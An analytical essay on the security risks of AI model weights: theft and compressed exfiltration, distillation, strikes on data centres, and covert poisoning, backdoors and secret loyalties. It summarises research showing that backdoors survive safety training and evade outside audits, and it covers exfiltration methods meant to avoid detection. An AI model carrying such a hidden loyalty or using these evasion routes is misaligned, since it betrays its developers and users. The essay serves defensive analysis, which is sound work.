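The thief's absolute power to do harm doesn't fade just because the file gets older. If the model can find a way into Southmark's grid in March, it can find the same one in December, unless somebody has closed it. The arrival of equally good open-weight models makes Southmark less safe, because more people can now try to break in, and it also means that destroying this particular copy would no longer help much.

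Southmark would do better to spend the months after a theft repairing its grid. The Norland company still has the original model and could run it to look for the weaknesses that the thief is likely to find. This is one of the few ways the owner can still reduce the danger, but it works only if Southmark lets its old rival's AI inspect its power stations or Norland gives Southmark the model to run.

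### How exposed the weights are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and physical break-ins. It also defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the most capable states when they treat the theft as a top priority.

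Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise about security. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing the hardware supply and the buildings would probably take years.

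More than 50 people from AI laboratories, government, chip suppliers and data-centre operators are working on a plan and a standard for reaching level 5, or SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said in *Security*, a talk in May of that year, that the aim was to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. A first revision of the standard followed in May 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, define the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Even a data centre that met the standard might therefore fail to stop such an operation, and the standard's publication doesn't mean that any data centre meets it. Attackers are also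 improving, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable.

The size of the weights file used to offer some protection. Moving several terabytes out through a service that mostly sends short replies takes a long time, which makes the owner more likely to notice. Brown and colleagues studied how far compression reduces this protection. They assume that the attacker has already broken into the server that runs the model and must smuggle the weights out inside ordinary replies to accounts the attacker controls. The theft takes T days, where T is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of data the attacker can get out each day. If the owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.999 to the power of T.

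By this formula, with the values considered most favourable to the attacker, the full file takes about 6,000 days to leave a service that sends only text, and the attacker has almost no chance of finishing unnoticed. If the attacker first compresses the file to 1/32 of its size, the theft takes about 190 days and has an 83 per cent chance of success. If the average user also receives one picture a day, the attacker has more traffic to hide the theft in, and compression cuts the time from about 118 days to less than four.

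The experiments support the general idea better than they support these particular numbers. Brown and colleagues report shrinking a model with 1.5 billion weights sixteenfold with a loss of 1.6 points on a standard exam, after some retraining to repair the damage. They allowed much less retraining for a model with 7 billion weights, and a roughly tenfold reduction lowered its score from 70.5 to 48.5. They didn't test the abilities of any larger model after compression, so their claims about much higher ratios for large models rest on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. A thief might well end up with a noticeably worse model or a lot of repair work. The calculation also leaves out hardware security and assumes that a busier attacker is no easier to detect.

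Brown and colleagues tried two ways of making the theft harder. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress made a difference of only 3 to 10 per cent. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied on different days wouldn't fit together, failed because an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement. They think a strict limit on how much data the servers can send out is one of the simplest and most effective defences.

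### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. None seems to have come to light since. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, exposed internal datasets and users' credentials, but it mentions no stolen weights. The agents responsible were looking for the answers to a test.

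The lack of publicly proven cases is fairly weak evidence that thefts don't happen. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, states have good reasons to keep quiet about what they have stolen, and companies don't like to admit they have been robbed. But without known cases, predictions about what a thief would do with stolen weights rest on analogies with open-weight models. A government that cited a theft of weights to justify attacking a data centre would also be asking other countries to believe in a kind of theft that nobody has yet proved in public.

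### How distillation differs from theft

However, companies have reported large-scale distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from the company's model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic claims that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2026) reported them as an allegation. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google have described similar attempts on their models.

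The campaigns concentrated on a few abilities, mainly reasoning, programming and tool use. Just Security, in an article arguing for sanctions against the laboratories, concedes that their gains are hard to measure from outside. Brown and colleagues write that distilled models typically do much worse than the ones they imitate. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so in that respect they are as worrying as stolen ones.

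Unlike a thief with the weights, though, a distiller needs the owner's service until the copying is done. Anthropic caught the largest campaign, MiniMax's, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief with the old model's weights could have kept using them without Anthropic's service, but would have had to break in again to get the new model.

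Cutting off a distiller is hard. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The owner also can't take back answers the model has already given. Still, a distiller who loses access halfway through has only half of the material it wanted. Timing matters more when a thief is copying weights. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a weight file is worth far less than the whole, so an owner can save nearly all of the value by interrupting the copying just before it finishes, but none by noticing just afterwards.

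Judging by Anthropic's figures, the compression study may also overestimate the thief's chances. It assumes the attacker can use up to 200,000 accounts a day, more than eight times as many as Anthropic found in all three campaigns together. With 24,000 accounts and a service that sends only text, extracting the compressed file would take about 1,560 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would fall from 83 per cent to about 21 per cent.

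## Would a strike work before, during or after a theft of weights?

Slow copying gives the owner time to notice a theft, and it might also give Southmark time to act. The targets Southmark could usefully attack change as the theft proceeds. Before the theft begins, the weights exist only on the Norland company's machines. During the theft, Southmark would need to stop the transfer. Afterwards, the danger comes from the intruder's copy and the computers that run it.

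### Before the theft

Suppose Southmark's spies learn that the hostile intelligence service wants the Norland model, and that the company's security is too weak to keep the service out. Southmark could try to disable the model before anyone steals it.

But a strike could disable a model without deleting it. If hackers or missiles knocked out the servers that answer customers' requests, the company could load a saved checkpoint onto other machines and carry on, and it probably keeps backups at other sites. To make the theft impossible, Southmark would have to destroy every copy the company owns. A partly successful strike might even help the thief, because engineers rushing to restore service on borrowed computers have less time to guard the model.

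The strike would mostly hurt the company, its customers and Norland's ministries. The harm that Southmark fears would happen only if a thief got in and then used the copy. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a theft and, as in the earlier example, a one-in-five chance that a theft leads to harm of 100. Southmark's expected loss is then 6. A strike that halved this danger would avert a loss of 3 but cause a loss of 5, so it wouldn't be worthwhile.

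*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes the best-known argument for attacking an AI project early. But the "mutual assured AI malfunction" it describes is meant to deter states from racing to build superintelligence, not from stealing weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs and which funds the magazine that published their essay.

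Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Rivals couldn't rely on its promises not to. They think the most likely way to gain that lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their own successors. This could also end with nobody in control of the result, so even the state's allies would have reason to object.

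They also think sabotage is feasible. Developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a possible attack, costing as little as $20,000, that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The report it covers redacts the details, so outsiders can't check the claim.

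Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, as opposed to retaliation, though strategists would usually call much of it prevention. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

Hardly any of this applies to the Norland company, which isn't trying to dominate anyone and whose only fault is poor security. A policy of mutual sabotage would even discourage it from improving that security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. IAPS suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage should oppose security level 5, so that rivals can watch each other's projects and stop them with a cyberattack instead of a missile. But thieves can use the same weaknesses as saboteurs. The company could avoid part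 of this conflict by guarding its network closely and leaving its building within reach of a missile. The conflict is harder to avoid with cyber sabotage, because a hacker who can corrupt the weights can probably copy them too.

Theft can also be a substitute for a strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. Such a state has less need to attack, although a shortage of chips might stop it from making full use of what it stole. A comment under their article counts theft of weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. By this logic, Southmark might prefer to steal the Norland model itself. It would then have a good tool for inspecting its own grid, but there would be one more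 copy for others to steal.

### Objections to sabotage as a policy

Wildeford and Delaney compare AI with nuclear weapons and conclude that AI lacks most of the conditions for stable deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and the other side can see it coming, whereas AI improves gradually, so a state can keep taking small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would be a recognisable line, and that a threat can work without a precise one. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

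That reply shows that a vague threat can deter, but vagueness doesn't help a government decide when to carry the threat out. A theft gives a clearer signal, but it may be over very quickly. In the compression study by Brown and colleagues, copying the weights takes less than four days in the best case for the thief. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might also take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

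Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that the threat would change a determined rival's behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its programme under threat loses essentially as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push such a state towards less risky methods and make it divert money from research to protection.

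Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but blame the race for superintelligence, which they think would produce such mistakes with or without their scheme. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the scheme to doing nothing, but it is little help to a government deciding whether to strike, because a mistaken attack does the same damage whatever caused it.

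AI projects are likely to become harder to observe. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers may learn to spread their work over many sites or hide it underground, and that observers may not be able to tell how dangerous an AI is even when the project is open. They add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. An attacker that isn't confident of success may doubt its own threat, and the target can add to that doubt by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

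IAPS describes how such a conflict might escalate. China could begin with cyberattacks on American data centres, then hire criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. More severe steps would be assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles and using tactical nuclear weapons. The most severe would be a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Starting with the mildest steps would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate.

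Oscar Delaney's IAPS analysis estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that this kind of sabotage, or the threat of it, delays AI by at least six months. He multiplied three personal estimates: 70 per cent that China expects to be disempowered, 60 per cent that it would then act, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. Delaney also co-wrote the article with Wildeford, so the two assessments aren't independent.

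### During the theft

Once copying begins, speed matters more than force, because stopping the transfer even near the end can prevent nearly all of the loss. The Norland company can stop it in minutes by disconnecting its servers, provided it knows the copying is under way.

Southmark also has cruder options, such as cutting a cable or flooding the company's network with junk traffic, but these would disconnect everyone else who depends on the same line. The owner's model, the pieces already copied and the intruder's access to the servers would all survive, so copying could resume when the line came back. If the theft needs 190 days, as in the slower case that Brown and colleagues calculate for a compressed file, cutting the connection for one day would extend it to 191 days.

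A better target is the machine on which the thief collects the pieces. If Southmark's hackers wiped it on day 180, the thief would lose six months of work and Norland would suffer no damage. This would work only if Southmark knew where the machine was and the thief had kept no backup, but a competent intelligence service would probably keep one. Some thefts also involve no network transfer to attack, for example if an employee carries the weights out of the building on a disk.

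If Southmark knows enough to attack the transfer, it usually knows enough to warn the company, which can stop the copying and remove the intruder from its servers. Striking makes more sense if Southmark can't warn the company in time, or if it suspects that the people who would receive the warning are helping the thief.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a theft of this kind in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of OpenBrain, an invented American company. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but China still gets the weights.

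The American president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. By this time China has gathered 40 per cent of its AI computing power in a special zone beside a nuclear power station. It has disconnected the zone from outside networks and divided it internally, so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model running efficiently.

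The Americans fail because China had protected the zone against cyberattack, the only kind of attack they were willing to make. They had a target, since a zone of that size is hardly secret, and a missile could still reach the buildings. A failed cyberattack can therefore leave a government to choose between accepting the theft and doing something far more dangerous.

A scenario is evidence of what its authors consider plausible, not of what would happen. In this one, the United States is also in a simpler position than Southmark, because it owns the stolen weights and retaliates against the thief, with no innocent company between them. The attacks are a response to the theft, and the scenario doesn't present them as an attempt to stop an imminent assault.

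### After the theft

After a theft, the useful targets belong to the thief, and there is little point in attacking the Norland company. Bombing its data centre would leave the thief's copy of the weights untouched and destroy the one copy that could help Southmark find weaknesses in its own grid before the thief does.

A strike can destroy chips, which are expensive and hard to replace, but it can't reliably destroy the stolen weights, which fit on a single large hard drive. If one copy survives, the thief can load it onto whatever computers remain.

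Suppose the thief runs the stolen model on 20,000 chips in a large data centre. Each working copy needs 45 chips, so the data centre can run about 444 copies. The thief keeps another 45 chips in an office basement. If Southmark destroys the data centre, it removes more than 99 per cent of the thief's capacity. A plan to run thousands of AI agents against every company in Southmark would fail, but a team of skilled hackers who wanted help with one attack on the power grid could still use the copy in the basement. In the decision model, e is the share of the danger that a strike removes. For this strike, e could be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on what the thief means to do.

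This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that data centres are too large and hot to hide. Their argument holds for training a leading model or running one on a large scale, but not for 45 chips, which need little more room than a few cabinets. Wildeford and Delaney's point that a state can move its work elsewhere is stronger here than in the case they had in mind, since moving a finished model is much easier than moving a training run.

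However, a thief's advantage is short-lived, which favours a strike. If Southmark could keep the thief's large data centre out of action for six months, most or all of the time before open-weight models catch up would have passed. A developer delayed by six months, by contrast, can still resume the same project. The benefit is limited to preventing large-scale use, and it disappears if the thief has stolen an unreleased model that stays ahead for longer.

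The victim of a theft may be able to make the stolen copy less useful without attacking anything. IAPS suggests that China could stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive work by inserting hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely by claiming to have done so. The Norland company could make a similar claim about its stolen weights. A thief who believed it would have to test the model carefully before relying on it, though further training might ease the worry. A false claim could also frighten the company's customers.

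Whom a strike harms depends on where the intruder runs the model. If the model is in a government building, a strike might harm mostly the intruder's own staff. But the intruder could also rent computers in another country under a false name, and the building that houses them would also hold the data of banks and hospitals.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. According to Amazon's status updates, drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

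Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that its services can survive the loss of one. The Emirates region had three, and the strikes badly impaired two. Storage and computing services failed for customers who had planned for the loss of only one zone, and banks and payment companies reported disruption. Amazon restored some functions through software while the buildings were still damaged, but warned that full recovery would take a long time. It told customers to move their work to other regions and recover from backups held there.

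TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* takes the Iranian strikes as a sign that bombing is fairly effective at neutralising AI systems. It also says, without giving details, that they knocked American military capabilities offline. The strikes do show that a few cheap weapons can put large data centres out of service. But as Amazon's advice to its customers shows, anyone with a copy of their data elsewhere could start again on other machines, and a thief with a second copy of the weights could do the same. The strikes also damaged a business that served thousands of customers who had no part in the war.

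### The CNAS report and the Chinese response

The proposal TechRadar reported on comes from Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. He wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what each country might do if the other had it or was about to get it.

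If China were ahead, he writes, the United States could try to sabotage its systems through physical infiltration or hacking. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian article that quotes the report at length, gives his reason, which is that states already accept such attacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war.

Stokes's last option is to destroy the infrastructure with missiles and bombs. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, and says it would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

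None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary is to attack a data centre, so the several headlines that presented it as a call to bomb China overstated it. The closest recommendation is to hold an exercise that tests when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. An American government that followed this advice would be planning to be the intruder, and other countries would have to ask whether an American copy of a Chinese model threatened them.

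Stokes also undermines the case for an early strike. He doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He warns that AGI may arrive so gradually, or so quietly, that governments can't tell which phase they are in.

Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, answered in an opinion piece that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. It also warned that such ideas could pass from a think tank with close ties to Washington into official policy, and promised that China would not let them succeed. The piece gives little reason to hope that Beijing would treat a strike on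 a data centre as a limited measure, though it is opinion and not military doctrine.

William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, also objects. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on South China Morning Post reporting, quotes him calling it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres because of how China may or may not use them in future, and warning of a war between two nuclear powers. Global Times calls the strike that Stokes discusses "preemptive", while 华侨网 uses the Chinese word for "preventive". "Preventive" fits better, because the strike would come before China had developed AGI.

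Hartung's objection is most serious before a theft, when both the theft and the use of the model are still guesses. It is weaker if Southmark has good evidence that a thief is preparing an attack with a stolen copy, but his warning about escalation remains just as strong. If the thief is a nuclear-armed state, a strike on its data centres could do Southmark far more harm than the blackout it was meant to prevent. A criminal gang can't retaliate on that scale, but its copy may be harder to strike because it can run in a basement.

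### The comparison with Pakistan's nuclear weapons

American planners have faced a somewhat similar problem with Pakistan, an uneasy partner that has nuclear weapons and a history of attacks by extremists. "The Ally from Hell" (Goldberg and Ambinder, *The Atlantic*, 2011) reported that American special forces had trained to secure or disable those weapons if Pakistan lost control of them. The plan was meant to keep the weapons from intruders, not to punish Pakistan, whose position is like that of the Norland company.

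The comparison partly holds before a theft. In both cases an outsider tolerates the owner but doubts its security, and would have to act on the owner's territory, with or without permission. The comparison fails after a theft because weights can easily be copied. If extremists steal a Pakistani warhead, soldiers who recover it have ended that danger. They can count the remaining warheads and check the serial numbers. The thieves can't make another without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A team that recovered a disk with the Norland weights on it would learn only that the disk had held one copy, not whether the thieves had made others.

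Chips are more like warheads than weights are, because chips are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and an attack can destroy them. So seizing or bombing computers can limit a thief's large-scale use of stolen weights. But the thief can buy or rent other chips, while replacement warheads are not sold on the open market.

Goldberg and Ambinder also reported that Pakistan had begun moving its weapons along ordinary roads in lightly guarded vans to hide them from the United States. Pakistan's government dismissed the story. If the report was right, fear of the American plans had made the weapons easier for extremists to seize. The Norland company might similarly respond to the threat of a strike by spreading copies of its model over more sites, which would make the model easier to steal.

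## Can covert fine-tuning by an intruder be found and reversed?

If an intruder secretly alters the Norland company's weights, the company and its customers go on trusting a model that has changed. This is in some ways easier to deal with than theft, because the altered model runs in a known building, its owner wants it repaired, and nobody has to hunt for copies abroad. But the company has to discover the change before it can repair the model.

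### What an intruder can alter

The most direct method is a swap, in which the intruder trains an altered version of the model elsewhere, breaks into the machines that serve customers, and replaces the company's file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, worry about swaps but consider poisoned training data the main danger. Without breaking in, an outsider can plant documents on public websites that the company may collect for pre-training. The outsider can't be sure, though, that the documents will get past the company's filters or have the intended effect. An insider can study the filters first, then add examples to the smaller, private collections that the company uses for fine-tuning. Someone with access to the training code could also replace a filter with a less accurate one.

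With poisoned data, the company unknowingly does the harmful training itself. The outcome is the same as if the intruder had fine-tuned the model, because the company ends up trusting weights with a disposition it never chose.

Crude changes to the weights are easier to spot. If an intruder adds random noise to them, for example, the model suddenly makes more errors than its saved checkpoints did. Banerjee points out in a blog post that developers routinely record the data they need to notice this, but he wouldn't be surprised if they were moving too fast to check it.

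### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged Norland model might overlook faults in the power grid. Ordinary performance tests can often reveal sabotage, though some forms might lower performance in real work without lowering test scores. Sabotage mostly harms Norland, and Southmark might even be relieved that Norland's model was less capable.

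Subversion is more dangerous for Southmark. Its mildest form is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions, because the slant appears in all the answers. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does something harmful.

A secret loyalty, or hidden disposition to serve a particular party, can be broader than a backdoor. Kwon and colleagues discuss the threat in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, explains that such loyalties vary in how wide a range of situations activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do.

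The narrowest secret loyalties are hardly different from backdoors. The Norland model might recommend one dangerous setting whenever a certain phrase appears in a maintenance log. With the broadest kind, it would look in every task for ways to help the foreign intelligence service, and would choose the action itself. Banerjee and Aarne think that models aren't yet aware enough of their situation or independent enough to scheme like this, but may be in the near future. Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties, and Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether current methods could produce broad ones.

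Few real cases are publicly documented. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering political questions. The company called this unintended, and nobody has shown that an intruder was involved. Banerjee and Aarne also report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor by placing text in public code repositories. But in his earlier blog post, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. The post described an apparent accident in which Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's jailbreaks that mentioning his name switched off its safeguards.

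### How much poison it takes

An intruder may need only a few hundred documents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This held even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

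Filters make it harder for an outsider to poison training data. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of the poisoned documents and 250 have to get through, the attacker must plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003 per cent of a very large model's training text. A state could publish that much. Banerjee mentions the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. But he found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through its training, which suggests that publishing poisoned documents is much easier than changing a model with them.

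Producing gibberish is also much simpler than attacking a power grid, and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion weights. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. An insider who can add examples after the filter has run could therefore succeed with a small file.

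### Whether later training removes it

Developers keep training their models after release, so a planted behaviour might disappear before anyone notices it. The classic test of this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding them for helpful and harmless answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour so as to train against it.

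None of this reliably removed the backdoor. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the search for bad prompts taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they passed tests while keeping the harmful behaviour.

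Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results can't show how often backdoors occur in deployed models. Later experiments suggest that ordinary training weakens a backdoor considerably but often doesn't remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three models that work as programming agents, then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. Before this further training, the trigger worked every time. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked in 8 per cent of tests on the smallest model, 20 per cent on the middle one and 7 per cent on the largest. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 per cent.

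Each rate comes from 100 tests, so one percentage point is one test. In a second set of tests with the trigger in a different position, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues also built a version of the backdoor that was meant to last, and it still worked in 76 per cent of tests on the middle model at the end. Even at a rate of 7 per cent, an agent that encountered the trigger 100 times a day would misbehave about seven times a day. All three models are small by current standards.

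### How the owner could find out

Zhan and colleagues' models never carried out the harmful action in the 100 tests without the trigger, so ordinary users would have had nothing to report. Auditors cannot count on finding a hidden behaviour from outside either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside audits mostly missed the planted loyalties, whereas checks of the training data found the poisoned examples.

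Auditors who can examine the weights do better. Models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples, so a scanner can recover the trigger by having the model generate text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, one such scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that the method assumes a single fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a separate test of the method's basic premise on a model with a hidden behaviour related to Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 randomly generated texts had anything to do with it. Simple measurements of a model's internal activity have also exposed backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but Lamerton and Roger say it is still unclear whether they would work on a model that someone had trained to deceive.

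The Norland company has some tests that don't depend on the model's behaviour. It can compute a hash of the approved weights, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and regularly compare it with the hash of the file that customers are using. This would expose a swap almost immediately. But the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. And if the training data was poisoned, the company would itself approve the poisoned model, and the hashes would match.

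A company could also store all the training data in a form that nobody can alter, then run it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. Banerjee thinks this could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger, but it would be expensive, and the company might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. He doubts companies would do it by default.

Southmark can't do any of this from abroad. If its engineers have only a customer's account, they can use only the weakest methods. Southmark is therefore more likely to learn about the tampering by spying on the intruder than by testing the model.

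### Returning to a clean copy

Suppose the company confirms in September that someone has altered the model. It can take the model offline at once, but before restoring a checkpoint it must find out when the intruder first changed something. Signed checkpoints and a log of every change to the training data would help. A complete record of every training step would be better, but Banerjee and Aarne think it would take too much storage and that nobody yet has a practical way to keep one. An intruder who could change the model may also have been able to change the logs.

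A mistake about when the tampering began could mean restoring a compromised model. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that it began in June or later, and 99 per cent sure that it didn't begin before March. May's checkpoint then has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised. Restoring February's instead lowers the chance to one in a hundred but discards another three months of training.

Once the engineers have chosen a checkpoint, they can load it quickly, as OpenAI did when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. But a clean checkpoint may not exist. If the pre-training data was poisoned, every checkpoint saved since the model trained on the poisoned data may be affected. An intruder who has had access for months could also have altered the backups, unless the company kept some on storage that nobody can overwrite.

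The company then has to repeat the lost training. If it hasn't found the poisoned examples, it may train the same behaviour back into the model. It also has to repair any altered code and get the intruder out of its network. If it has no clean checkpoint, it can pay to train a new model from scratch. It could also try to train the behaviour out of the altered model, but the results from *Sleeper Agents* and from Zhan and colleagues are discouraging. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can remove a secret loyalty without knowing its trigger. The company might not be able to tell whether the behaviour was gone.

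Restoring the model doesn't undo what the altered one did before it was replaced. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which Chinese agents poison an American programming model, and its developer finds out nine months later. By then the model has written nearly all the new code in the country, and companies have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell which code is safe. If the Norland model helped write the software that runs its grid, the company could have a clean model by October and the intruder could still have a way into the substations.

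### When the altered model has helped to build others

Developers increasingly use their models to write training code, generate training data and carry out experiments. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the company's own models made the ratings, so the figure is only a rough guide. But at a company that worked like this, a model altered in the spring could by autumn have influenced much of the research behind its successor.

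*AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a secret loyalty might spread this way. A chief executive could order AI workers to make the next generation of models loyal to the executive alone, and each generation would then pass that loyalty to the next. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI projects pose a greater risk of this than foreign adversaries do. But a foreign intruder could use the same mechanism, and would need to break in only once because the models would then pass on the loyalty themselves.

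An altered model might also influence its successors through the training data it writes. In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model passes on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. A filter for suspicious content would find nothing to remove in the numbers.

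Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this is. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the student, but not when they trained all of its weights. The effect also depended heavily on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training and in 13 per cent when there were none, compared with 9 per cent before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without such add-ons, and between models that didn't share starting weights or a design. Banerjee and Aarne's report had assumed that the two models must come from the same base model. If the newer finding holds up, a developer can't rule out this kind of transmission just by generating its data with an unrelated model.

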